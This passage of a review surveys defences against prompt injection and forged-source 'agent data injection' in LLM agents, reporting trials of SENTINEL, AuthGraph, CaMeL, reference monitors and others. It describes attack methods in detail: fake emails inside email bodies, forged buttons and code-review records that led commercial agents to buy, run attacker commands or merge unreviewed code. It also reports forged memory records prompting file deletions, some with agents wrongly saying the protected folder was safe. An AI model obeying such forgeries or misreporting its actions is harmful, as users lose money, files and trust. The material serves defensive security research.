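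Without a defence, the attack on the medical-records agent succeeded in all 50 trials on each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B). A keyword filter made no difference, and neither did A-MemGuard, which looks for notes that disagree with the majority. With SENTINEL, the attack never succeeded. SENTINEL also reduced attack success from 52% to 6% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% on a shopping agent. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 honest notes.

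Karamchandani and colleagues then removed the layers one at a time, using the medical-records agent on GPT-4o-mini. Attack success returned to 100% when they removed the Reasoning Guard, but stayed at zero when they removed any other layer or kept only the guard.

However, the researchers had compiled the guard's list of stock phrases by studying the templates that generated the attack. When they reworded the attack with knowledge of the guard's patterns, the guard gave no significant protection, though they call that test preliminary and give no figure for it. So although the Reasoning Guard contains two source-based checks, in this trial it mostly worked as a content filter built for one attack, with the usual weakness to rewording.

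### Why source alone is not enough

A forged note can be a plain false statement that doesn't imitate the agent's reasoning. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 such statements to an assistant's memory, where they made up 1.2% of the stored notes. One gave the wrong number of playlists on the user's music account. The assistant's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. The memory system's content filter, which caught 83% of injected instructions in a separate test, rejected none of the 360. A filter could recognise the false playlist count only if it had access to the user's real number of playlists.

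Karunanidhi then tried favouring notes from trusted sources. When the system searches its memory, it ranks each note by how closely it matches the question, plus a bonus if the source is trusted. With the default settings, this bonus could offset a match-score gap of at most 0.175. The false notes were worded like the questions the assistant would be asked, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the bonus had no measurable effect.

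A larger bonus raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most of the untrusted notes were harmless. But accuracy was 4% in another memory, where the notes needed to answer the questions came from untrusted sources. The system had shut out everything untrusted, so it retrieved none of the needed notes for any of 120 questions.

PIPES avoids this by not treating low trust as a violation. A comparable rule might have helped here, because the false notes looked like exchanges between the user and the assistant but came through an untrusted channel. SENTINEL describes a source-mismatch signal for almost this situation, though Karunanidhi did not test such a check.

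### Tracing an action's arguments

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It checks whether each important argument (a value the agent supplies, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment) came from a source that the user's request allows.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. Before the agent begins, a planning model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, but none of the emails or web pages the agent will see. The planner produces an "authorization graph", which lists the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each important argument. An argument may have to appear in the user's request, be copied exactly from a particular tool's output, or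 be worked out from that output. The planner can also leave an argument unrestricted. Here, it requires the flight code to come from the flight search.

As the agent works, another model builds a second graph from the record of the run. This graph contains the user's request, each tool's output, the agent's decisions and the links between them. The model reads everything the agent reads, so a planted instruction can mislead it too. Wang and colleagues accept this and call the result the "injected reasoning graph". The checker takes only the sequence of tool calls from this graph and looks for argument values in the original tool output.

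Suppose an attacker has planted a flight code in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book that flight. The checker compares the graphs in three stages:

1. If the plan has finished and the agent calls a tool outside the permitted set, the checker blocks the call.
2. If the agent calls an unexpected tool earlier, a language model decides whether the call is a reasonable extra step. Checking the calendar is fine, but opening an unrelated website is suspicious.
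3. If the tool is permitted, the checker traces the arguments. Booking a flight is part of the plan, but the planted code appears only in the hotel results, while the flight search returned two other codes. The argument therefore has the wrong source.

The checker can report specifically that the flight code should have come from the flight search but did not. It can do this without identifying the attacker's goal.

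The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-4o. AgentDojo is a widely used set of banking, travel, office and chat tasks with planted instructions.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| PromptArmor | 8% | 71% | 2% | 4% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
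| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

On AgentDyn, all the defences stopped nearly every attack, so they differed in how much legitimate work the agent could still do. AuthGraph reduced benign utility more with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, from 50% to 37% on AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, an agent using AuthGraph took 1.9 times as long as an undefended agent and used 4.2 times as many tokens.

All three stages helped reduce attack success. On AgentDojo, the rate was 1% with all three in place, 12% without the hard block on leftover calls, 21% without the tool-name check and 18% without the argument check.

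PromptArmor's AgentDyn results show why comparing figures across papers can mislead. In this trial, PromptArmor stopped 98% of attacks, but the agent completed only 4% of its tasks. In the PIPES trial, the agent running on Gemma completed 97% of its AgentDyn tasks with PromptArmor, but nearly half of the attacks succeeded. The two trials used different agents and different models to run the filter. The PIPES attacker also revised its attacks after every failure, whereas AgentDojo and AgentDyn supply fixed ones. Comparing AuthGraph's 1% or 2% with PIPES's 2.3% is therefore of little use in choosing a defence.

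### What argument tracing can miss

AuthGraph identifies sources by tool, which is sometimes too coarse. In the restaurant example, the platform's rating and the merchant's tags come from the same listing tool. If the false rating leads the agent to order from the attacker's restaurant, the argument check would pass because the restaurant's identifier came from the permitted tool. PIPES can catch this attack because it distinguishes fields within one tool's output.

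When the argument check can't find a value in the permitted tool's output, a language model decides whether to approve it. Under the published instructions, this model must approve the value unless it can quote a planted instruction from that output, and must not treat an untraceable value as evidence of an attack. In the flight example, the planted text is in the hotel listing, so a model that saw only the flight results and followed these instructions would have to approve the booking. This fallback seems to turn the argument check back into a search for suspicious text, although the ablation shows that the check did stop attacks.

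The fallback is useful because agents often rephrase, reformat or calculate values before using them. A strict match would block an agent that changed "15 June" to "2026-06-15". *AGATE* (2026), which tested another source-checking defence on 153 recorded attack chains, also found that rewritten arguments and legitimate reuse of content cause problems for checks that match text.

AuthGraph can miss an attack when the user tells the agent to trust a source. For example, a user might ask the agent to invite Alice to a project and say that her address is in a certain file. If an attacker has changed the address in the file, AuthGraph does not detect it, because the agent calls the same tools and takes each argument from the same source as it would without the attack. Wang and colleagues regard this as a risk the user chose to take, and leave such cases out of their results. About 40% of AgentDyn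 tasks involve this kind of trust. In a sample of 60, two attacks got past the checker this way, so counting them would add about three percentage points to the attack success rate in that sample.

This matters for the company that pays invoices by email. If the user writes "pay the invoices in the mailbox", a planner might reasonably let the agent take account numbers from the emails, and the thief's new account would then pass the check. To block it, the planner would have to require that account numbers come from the supplier record. But the planner reads only the request and the tool list, so the company would need to supply that rule.

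### Can an attacker shape the standard?

*APEX* (October 2026) raises a more basic objection to defences that trace provenance. These defences usually have to reconstruct where a value came from after the agent has read the attacker's text. A model may lose a source label when it summarises, or may build a misleading graph because it has read the injection. If the defence then judges an action by that reconstruction, the attacker has influenced both the action and the standard used to judge it. *APEX* includes AuthGraph among the defences it criticises, but notes that AuthGraph builds one of its graphs from the user's request alone.

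The objection does not apply to that graph as the planner first produces it, because the planner has not yet seen any tool output and so nothing in an email or web page can affect the plan. This assumes that the tool list is clean. In MCPTox, one of the benchmarks in the *APEX* trial, attackers plant text in the tool descriptions, which AuthGraph's planner would read before making its plan. Wang and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that attackers cannot change tool definitions.

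The reconstructed graph is more exposed to attack, though perhaps less than *APEX* suggests. AuthGraph's checker ignores the agent's reasoning as recorded in the graph and searches the original tool output instead. A misled model could still record the sequence of calls wrongly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the graph may let some attacks through. Ordinary software could avoid part of this problem by taking the sequence of calls directly from the log.

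The objection does apply to tasks that the planner cannot fully plan in advance. If a user asks the agent to reply to urgent emails, the planner cannot know which are urgent until the emails have been read. AuthGraph handles this by letting the planner see the actual tool output and write a further plan. From then on, the attacker's text can affect the standard. A list of permitted tools, fixed before the run, limits the damage. An attacker could not add a bank transfer to a task that allows only replies, but might still influence who receives a reply or what the planner accepts as the source of an address.

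*APEX* avoids this by turning the user's request into a fixed contract before the agent reads anything. The contract can specify how a value must be chosen as well as where it comes from. For example, it could require the agent to pay the account in the row with the highest score, so another account in the same table would fail. However, *APEX* cannot fully handle a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", because the email defines the task. The *APEX* trial reports no successful attacks on five benchmarks and a 0.56% attack success rate on a sixth. It compares *APEX* with 13 other defences but not with AuthGraph, so no direct test shows how much the difference between the two matters in practice.

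A simpler way to keep outsiders from shaping the standard is to make the decision again without their text. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, tested this on models that return only a choice, a score or a probability. Comments from outsiders that added no new facts reversed about a third of one model's correct decisions. The researchers' gate repeats the decision without the comments and uses the second answer if the two differ. It blocked every attack they replayed. This method suits decisions that outsiders should not influence, but the invoice agent has to take the amount and due date from an outsider's email, so it cannot repeat its work without the email.

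### How much the wording still matters

If a checker judges by source, rewording an attack should make little difference. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a defence that learns from an agent's past runs which actions normally follow one another and where their arguments usually come from. The defence then checks unfamiliar cases against a list of known values and, as a last resort, uses a language model. It blocked 91.5%, 92.3% and 90.8% of attacks across three styles of planted instructions.

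In one of their examples, the user wants to email a colleague called Lily in some tasks, while in others a planted instruction tells the agent to email her. A list of approved recipients must either allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry can tell them apart because her address comes from the user's request in one case and from untrusted text in the other.

The three styles in the wording test were all instructions, so the test does not cover false claims that look like ordinary data. The language model used as a last resort checks retrieved text for commands and claims of authority, so that stage is partly a content filter. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it will not reliably catch a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number on it. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to identify where each argument came from, although it checks some of these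 answers against the original text.

Sequeira and colleagues' headline result, 94.3% of successful attacks blocked and 95.1% of honest runs allowed, comes from testing the rules on the same runs they used to create them. When they tested the same type of rules on runs they had held back, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks but allowed only 87.1% of honest runs.

*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely each sentence in a document is to be an injection, given the document's professional field. The system then rewrites the suspicious sentences while preserving the facts. Although PARSE's full name includes "provenance-aware", it judges sentences by their content and doesn't check who wrote them or what the writer was entitled to state.

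Pai tested it on 122 tasks using real documents, including company filings and medical abstracts, with planted passages in the same professional style. Attack success fell from 25.4% (31 attacks) to 15.6% (19 attacks). This drop was not statistically significant after a correction for testing seven defences. Benign utility fell from 91.8% to 86.9%.

In the documents Pai could analyse, the planted sentences had an average suspicion score of 0.41, compared with 0.02 for the genuine ones. But only 42% of the planted sentences scored high enough for the strongest rewriting. Another weakness is that PARSE must keep every statement it classifies as a fact, so an attacker's false statement will reach the agent if it reads like a fact.

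## Trials in which the source information itself is forged

The checkers in the previous section, including PIPES, depend on reliable information about each text's source. Choi and colleagues tested attacks that make the model misread the real source information without changing it.

Suppose a thief emails the accounts mailbox from his own address and makes part of the body look like a second email from the finance director. The mail server correctly authenticates the message as the thief's, and the agent's mail tool returns one record with the thief's address in the sender field. But the model may treat that record as two emails, one of them from the director. In that case the trust anchor is still correct, but the model isn't relying on it. No server check could have caught the fake email, because it never passed through the mail server as a separate message.

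Choi and colleagues call forging source information "agent data injection." In their tests, published in July 2026, it succeeded about half the time against an agent that resisted almost all planted instructions.

### Trusted and untrusted data in the same record

Their division of an email record into trusted and untrusted values, described earlier, extends to everything an agent reads. The tool or the agent generates trusted data by its own logic, including field names, a web page's address, the number a browser agent assigns to each button, and the record of which tools the agent has called. Untrusted data is anything an attacker can control, directly or indirectly, such as a product review that a tool copies from a web page. "Trusted" describes where a value came from and doesn't guarantee that the value is true.

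Let M(I, T, U) be the model's output when it reads instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. The attacker can only add text A to the untrusted part. An injected instruction works when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

so the model responds almost as if the user or developer had written the attacker's text. Agent data injection works when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

and the model responds almost as if the tool had written it. The instructions are the same on both sides of the second formula. The agent therefore carries on with the user's task, but uses false information about who said what or what has already happened. A defence that only keeps instructions apart from data can't help, because the forgery is data and the model treats it as data.

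### Why a model can see two records where software sees one

Tools usually return records as text, with punctuation and labels showing where each field begins and ends. Ordinary software reads this text with a parser that follows fixed rules. The parser treats everything inside an email's body field as part of the body, even if it looks like another email. Older attacks on databases and websites had to match the parser's syntax exactly, so developers could stop them by marking dangerous characters as plain text.

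A language model infers boundaries from what the text looks like rather than from fixed rules, so an imitation boundary can work even if a parser would reject it. Marking its characters as plain text doesn't reliably help, because the model may still treat them as a boundary.

Choi and colleagues first measured this in models running outside an agent. Their 157 test cases covered calendar events, stored files, emails, paper reviews, web pages, and GitHub issues and comments. The models answered simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's data.

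| Model | Structured records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered correctly 81% to 85% of the time on records and at least 97.8% of the time on web pages. Their high accuracy on genuine web pages did little to protect them from forged ones.

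The web figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they may be based on as few as 15 attacks per model. If so, the gap between the two Claude models could be due to chance, but the gap between the two Gemini models is too large for that.

In tests on GPT-5.2, the researchers also varied the punctuation of the forgeries. On records, five imitations that a parser would reject succeeded between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time. Accuracy mattered more on web pages, where an attacker could copy the real format exactly. The exact copy worked every time, while inexact copies succeeded 20% to 53.3% of the time.

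### Coherent forgeries work better

The default forgery for structured records imitated a complete record. When the researchers instead added false fields that did not form a valid record, the success rate fell from 31.3–43.3% to 11.8–20.0% across the six models.

A check that looks only for coherence would catch the forgeries that were least likely to work in these trials and let through the ones that worked best. An attacker who learned of the check could also make an incoherent forgery coherent by filling in the rest of the record. The attacker writes all the parts that agree, just as the sender of a spoofed email writes both the name and the matching job title.

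A more useful check would compare the model's reading of the input with the parser's. In the invoice example, the parser found one email, but the agent is about to act on two. If the agent says the director asked for the payment, ordinary software can look for a record with the director's address in the real sender field and report a conflict if there isn't one. Choi and colleagues did not test this. The check would require the agent to identify the record behind each action, and it would help little when a tool returns plain text without fields.

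### Random tags

Another defence makes genuine fields hard to imitate. Each time a tool returns a record, the software adds a new random six-character tag to the name of every real field, and the prompt includes an instruction to trust only fields with that tag. On web pages, the software uses random identifiers instead of the usual sequential numbers. The attacker has to write the forgery before the tag exists, and so would have to guess it. If the characters are lower-case letters and digits, there are 36⁶ possible tags, or about 2.2 billion, so a correct guess is very unlikely.

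In the test of models alone, random tags reduced attack success on records to between 0% and 3.0%. On web pages, success fell to zero when the attacker didn't have the correct tag. When Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the correct tag, success on web pages rose to between 60% and 100%, which was higher than with no tags on four of the six models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 73.3% with a correctly guessed tag and 33.3% with ordinary numbering. The researchers don't explain the increase, but perhaps the model treated an unpredictable identifier as a sign that the entry was genuine.

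With the records, a forgery with the correct tag did no better than one without it, and the success rate stayed at or below 3.0%. This is stranger, because if the protection came only from keeping the tag secret, revealing the tag should have removed that protection. The extra instruction in the prompt may have made the models more careful about structure in general, or the unfamiliar field names may have spoiled the imitation in some other way. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

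The researchers also tried stripping all untrusted text of punctuation that might confuse the model. On records, this worked about as well as tags, but on web pages attacks still succeeded as much as 26.7% of the time. It also damaged links and file paths, which honest tasks need. The share of correct answers to honest questions fell to about 70% on records and to between 67% and 81% on web pages.

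### Nine configurations of one agent

For the agent tests, Choi and colleagues used the 96 honest tasks in AgentDojo and added 108 forgeries. They ran both sets on an agent using GPT-5.2, first with no added defence and then with each of eight defences, three of which are versions of CaMeL.

| Defence | What it does | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
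| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | A planner chooses the steps, and separate agents carry them out | 40.7% |
| Random field tags | Software marks genuine fields with an unpredictable tag | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A model that cannot call tools reads the untrusted text | 25.0% |
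| CaMeL, normal mode | Also labels values by source and checks the labels | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tools the agent may call and with which arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also labels whatever depends on a decision based on untrusted text | 0% |

The undefended agent completed 83 of the 96 honest tasks (86.5%). The completion rate fell only slightly with random tags (to 83.3%) and Progent (to 81.4%), but CaMeL's strict mode reduced it to 36.5% (35 tasks).

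Only 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 planted instructions succeeded against the same agent without an added defence, and no more than 0.7% succeeded with any of the added defences. The instructions come from a fixed list, so these low rates don't show that GPT-5.2 could withstand an attacker who adapts, but they do show that resistance to familiar commands doesn't carry over to forged data.

Prompt Guard 2, a content filter from Meta, detected none of the 108 forgeries but 326 of the 935 instructions (34.9%). With the filter in place, 50.0% of forgeries succeeded. That is one more than with no filter, a difference most likely due to chance.

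AlignmentCheck, also from Meta, reviews actions instead of incoming text. It approved the agent's behaviour in 94 of the 108 attacks and flagged the other 14 for human review. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14. A person who received one of the other 13 alerts would have first investigated the wrong thing. As in the restaurant example, the harmful action still looked like what the user had asked for.

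IsolateGPT protects the plan from outside text, but a forged value can still enter a step that was already in the plan. Choi and colleagues suspect that IsolateGPT's small advantage came from giving each executor a narrow job, which made the model focus more on the expected format.

Progent blocked forgeries when its rules covered the value the attacker had corrupted. For example, a rule that limits payments to known suppliers would stop a forged account number, but a rule that permits payments to anyone would not. Progent let through 24 attacks, compared with 25 for CaMeL's normal mode and 27 for CaMeL without policies. These counts are too close to show which of the three is best.

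Random tags did much worse here than in the test of GPT-5.2 alone, where 3.0% of forgeries against records succeeded. Most of the successful attacks on the tagged agent added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. In a typical case, the agent had to add up the transactions in a bank history that included a false one. The false transaction had the wrong tag, which clearly signaled a conflict in the prompt, but the agent included it in the total anyway. Software that added up the transactions from the parsed list would have ignored it.

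Only nine of the 108 forgeries were in banking tasks, while 55 were in office tasks such as handling email and files. The overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a payment agent would fail.

### How CaMeL tracks the source of a value

Data-flow tracking labels each value with its source and carries the label through every later step. Microsoft's FIDES does this too. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines it with two separate models. An invoice task would run roughly as follows:

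1. The main model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. It never sees the text of an email.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the values the task needs, such as an account number. It can't call tools.
3. Software stores each value in a variable with a label for its source. If the agent calculates a new value from it, the new value inherits the label.
4. Before a tool runs, software checks the labels against a policy. A company could require, for example, that the account number in any payment come from its supplier record.

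Without labels and policies, this design prevents an email from giving orders to the main model, but not from supplying false values. The 25.0% figure arose because the forgeries caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong sender or identifier, which the main model then used.

Normal mode should have caught many of these cases. But when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output at step 2, the new variable didn't inherit the "untrusted" label, so the policy check treated it as safe. Choi and colleagues concluded that this was an implementation bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% therefore measures only that version, and a corrected normal mode might do considerably better.

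Strict mode also tracks implicit flows, in which untrusted text affects an action without supplying any of its values. For example, under the rule "if the email is from the director, pay the supplier using the account on record", the account number comes from the company's own record, so it is labelled trusted. But the decision to pay depends on the sender's identity, which the quarantined model extracted from the email and an attacker may have forged. Strict mode carries the untrusted label from the condition to the payment, so the policy can block it.

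None of the 108 forgeries succeeded in strict mode. A defence with a true failure rate of 2.7% would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result, although a sound label and a complete policy should stop this kind of attack by design. The larger reservation is that the agent completed only 35 tasks instead of 83. This also gave attackers fewer chances, so some forgeries may have failed because the agent never finished the work.

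Much of that burden seems hard to avoid if a model extracts the information. Once a model has read the trusted sender field and the untrusted body together, any sender it reports could have come from either, so a careful system has to label the answer untrusted even when it is correct. For an email record, ordinary software can instead copy the sender directly from its field and keep the trusted label, but this doesn't work for a long web page whose useful information has no fixed fields. Choi and colleagues note that fine-grained tracking tends to be most burdensome for such material, and that writing complete policies for everything an agent does is also difficult.

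Trust labels inside the model might also help. If software assigned a trust level to each field of an email in Zhang and colleagues' transformer design, text in the body that imitated a sender field would still have the body's trust level. They tested the design only against injected instructions, so it is still a guess that it would help with forged data.

### False claims that stay in their own field

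An attacker may not need to forge a field. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which someone makes a claim about a matter that another source should settle. In one, a buyer disputes a purchase, and the user tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, where the authorised amount is $899.99. In the submitted evidence, the buyer asks for $1,074.99 and gives a false reason, such as a policy that adds $175 for repairs.

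The Amazon group wrote several versions of each attack, all aimed at the same harmful result. Some were direct requests that stated what the agent should do. Others misstated a rule, the consequences of an action, the available options, the meaning of a figure or the current situation. Across the tests, a defence that detects and removes injections reduced the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, but false claims about what a figure meant still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false claims about the current situation 12.1%.

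A defence based on tool policies hardly helped, with 15.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 17.0% without it. The agent had to issue a refund, so the policy allowed the refund tool, and the amount became known only during the task. Progent's larger improvement against forged data therefore seems to depend on the tasks. Rules written from the user's request can protect a value that the request contains, but they do little to protect one that the agent must look up.

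CaMeL-style policies could require the refund amount to come from the order record, but someone has to write that rule, as with the contracts in PIPES. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues point out that labels and policies can't establish whether the admitted source is truthful or has authority over that subject.

### Warnings and headers written in plain text

Many agents mark outside messages as untrusted with just a label in the prompt. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested such labels on messages between agents. A2A, the standard protocol for these messages, authenticates the sender through the network connection rather than in the message, so the text that reaches the model has no verified link to its sender.

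When the source information was genuine, a strong warning reduced the share of malicious requests that agents failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. A weaker warning achieved a quarter to half of that reduction. Han then added a forged header that made the message appear to come from the local user. The interaction odds ratio was 2.10, which means that if the strong warning divided the odds of failure by 10 without the forged header, it would divide them by a little under 5 with it. The warning still helped overall, though the effect of the forgery varied between the programs running the agents.

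Notes about past tasks had a bigger effect than any of the labels. Agents were more likely to accept a malicious request if their memory recorded earlier successes, and less likely if it recorded failures. Han held the authentication method constant, so the results don't show how agents would respond to a message with a verified signature.

Forged authority can also make an agent stop when it should continue. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a run in which a fake compliance notice halted an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the software added a provenance tag, the agent checked it against trusted metadata and finished the job. In another run the agent dismissed the same notice even though there was no tag, so these examples can't show how much the tag contributed.

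### Attacks on commercial agents

Choi and colleagues demonstrated agent data injection on widely used products. In each case the user asked for something ordinary.

| What the attacker forged | Products affected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of a button on a shopping page | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The agent clicked "buy" while summarising reviews |
| The author of a comment on a software project | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent ran the attacker's command on the developer's computer |
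| The record of a code check | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent merged malicious code that it had never examined |
| The sender of an email | ChatGPT, Claude | The agent told the user that somebody else had written it |
| The author of a Slack message | Claude Code | The agent attributed the attacker's text to the channel's administrator |

In the second attack, the user had sensibly told the agent to apply only a fix suggested by one of the project's maintainers. The agent followed that instruction but was wrong about who had suggested the fix. In the third attack, the agent's own history was forged. Any rule such as "merge only after reviewing the code" would appear to have been satisfied, unless software checked the real log of tool calls.

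The attacker has to know how the agent formats its data. This was a weak obstacle because the researchers recovered the format for every product they attacked, including those that assemble the data on the company's own servers.

Human approval wasn't an independent check either. The coding agents asked before running a command, but the explanation they showed the user came from the same mistaken reading. Claude Code, for example, described the attacker's software as something the maintainer had suggested. A more useful approval prompt would take the author's name directly from GitHub's record, so the user could see that a stranger had posted the comment. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but didn't identify the button.

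The researchers reported the problems to the companies before publication. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied by the time the paper appeared. *Agent Data Injection*, an account by the Vietnamese security company FPT IS, dates the reports to January 2026. It also cites Choi, who said to The Hacker News in July that the team had not been told of any released or planned fix. The team knew of no real attacks of this kind.

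Newer models did not solve the problem. In the July 2026 blog post *Agent Data Injection*, Choi reports that the shopping attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.8. According to FPT IS, it also worked on Claude Sonnet 5. The Opus agent placed the order before it recognised the deception and refused to click "OK". Gemini 3 Pro resisted forged web pages much better than Gemini 3 Flash did, though it still failed a third of the time, so FPT IS goes slightly too far when it concludes from the retest that a stronger model doesn't help.

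CompSec Lab, the Seoul National University group where Choi works, has since posted about other security projects, including one prompted by a data leak disclosed in October 2026. The lab does not mention a fix or another retest in those posts.

OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the shopping attack because it already gave buttons random identifiers. These identifiers protect the link between a button and its identifier, but not the sender's name on an email. ChatGPT, also from OpenAI, reported the forged sender as real.

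## Trials of identity and permission checks outside the model

A reference monitor is ordinary software outside the model that must approve an input or an action before it takes effect. It compares keys, dates, account numbers and permissions, so an attacker can't change the result by rewording a message. But it can check only facts recorded in a form that software can compare.

### One signed record, from writing to payment

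Suppose the company's supplier system confirms a supplier's account number and saves it as a note in the invoice agent's memory. Signing software adds a short tag, computed from the note and a secret key by a standard method called HMAC:

tag = HMAC(key; content, source, time, scope, nonce)

The content is the account number, and the source is the supplier system. The scope limits the note to payments to that supplier. The nonce is a random number that the software uses only once. Changing any of these fields changes the tag, and only someone with the key can compute the new tag.

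1. When the agent retrieves the note, the monitor recomputes the tag before the text enters the prompt. If someone has altered a digit or replaced the source, the tags differ and the monitor drops the note.
2. An attacker can replay a valid record by copying it whole, without knowing the key. The monitor therefore checks the record's age and whether it has seen the nonce before. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that rejects any record more than 300 seconds old.
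3. The model reads the note and proposes a payment.
4. Before the payment tool runs, the monitor looks for a separate permission that covers this payment. In the design that Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes, a user's approval specifies the tool, the payee, the amount and the time, and works once. If the payee changes after the user approves, the approval no longer matches.

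A five-minute limit suits a message, but an agent may still need a memory a month later. A single-use nonce would also stop the agent from reading the same memory twice. Louck applies the single-use rule to the approval instead of the memory, which seems a better fit.

Tags on individual records don't reveal that a record is missing, so the monitor has nothing to reject if an attacker deletes the supplier's note. HMAC also uses the same key for signing and checking, so any system that can check a record could forge one. Companies that exchange records with each other can use public-key signatures instead, as DKIM does for email.

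### Forged memories and three ways to count deletions

Before testing the monitor, Leong measured how models behave without one. The agent was a file assistant that could delete files. Its memory contained a genuine instruction to preserve a project folder and a forged record that claimed authority for a clean-up. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory but did not forbid deletion.

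Leong wrote 50 versions of the forgery and ran each ten times on 29 models, which left 14,294 trials after errors were excluded. Leong simulated the file system, so the outcome was whether the model called the delete tool. The revised version of the study, from October 2026, gives three rates for the same trials.

| What counts as a deletion | Average across models | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
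| A call that names the protected folder | 1.21% | Misses calls on the folder that contains it |
| A call that covers the protected folder, including one on its parent | 12.9% | Leong chose it after seeing the data |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | Includes calls on unrelated folders |

Leong had set the first rule before collecting the data. None of the 50 forgeries named a folder, so each model had to choose one, and it usually chose the protected folder's parent. The first rule scored 1,659 of these calls as if the agent had left the protected folder alone, but on a real file system, deleting the parent and everything in it would also delete the protected folder.

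Two judge models read the text that accompanied nearly all of these calls. In 94.4% of cases the agent reported deleting the workspace, a parent folder or all the files. In 62.1% it also said or implied that the protected folder was safe.

The 12.9% figure therefore seems closest to the harm that the preservation record was meant to prevent. Its 95% interval runs from 6.6% to 20.1%, and it averages over 29 models whose rates varied widely. Eight never made such a call, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 41.4% of trials. When the memory held no forged record, the rate was about 0.1%.

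A smaller experiment tested whether the claim of authority mattered. This time the system prompt forbade deletion and the user asked the agent to delete something. When a memory record included a claim that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models tried to delete in 53 of 150 trials. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 50 of those attempts and tried in every one of its trials. There were no attempts when a record of the same length contained only a reason for the deletion.

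False authority mattered much less when nothing prohibited the deletion. In another test with a permissive prompt, each of the ten models obeyed a casual request in memory at least 71 times in 150. Six of them obeyed it more often than they obeyed the forged order.

The October revision also withdraws the first version's claim that a model recognised forged authority and obeyed it anyway. The original scoring searched for phrases such as "fabricated", but most of the matches were sentences in which the model denied that anything was fabricated. When Leong repeated the test with full records and two judge models, only 25 of 509 deletions came with a statement that the claim was forged or unverified.

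### Probes that read the formatting

Leong also trained probes, similar to the role probes described earlier, on four open-weight models. The probes were 97.5% to 100% accurate at identifying whether text was formatted as a system prompt, a user message, a retrieved document or a memory. When Leong removed the role markers, accuracy fell to chance.

A control test on two of the models checked whether the probes could detect anything more abstract than formatting. It held constant or balanced the role marker, position and instruction, and varied whether the text attributed the instruction to the user or to a retrieved document. The probe could distinguish the two sources, but it could distinguish equally well between two differently worded phrases that attributed the instruction to the same source. It also performed too well at the earliest layer, where a model has done little more than take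 in the words. This halted the test under a rule set in advance.

The test showed that wording was enough to explain the probe's accuracy. That accuracy is therefore not evidence that the models represent provenance in the abstract, though they may still do so.

### What the reference monitor stopped

The monitor trials used a real directory tree and three models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor checked each record before the model saw it. It also checked each attempted deletion against a permission token issued in advance by software and never shown to the model.

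| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The monitor rejected all of them |
| Validly signed attack, no token | 150 | The models attempted 123 restricted calls, and none ran |
| Validly signed attack, target outside the token's scope | 108 | None of the attempted deletions ran |
| Validly signed attack, target inside the token's scope | 42 | A deletion ran in 31 |
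| Honest deletion with a token | 150 | A deletion ran in 120 |
| Honest request that needed no token | 150 | The agent used a tool in 146 |

Across all 1,350 trials, the software removed no file outside a token's scope. The 750 rejections test only whether the code works correctly. A record signed with the wrong key has the wrong tag, and code that compares tags properly will reject it every time. The monitor rejected these records before calling any model, so changing the model made no difference. The trials show that five checks worked as intended, but they don't measure how often a resourceful attacker would find a bug or steal the key.

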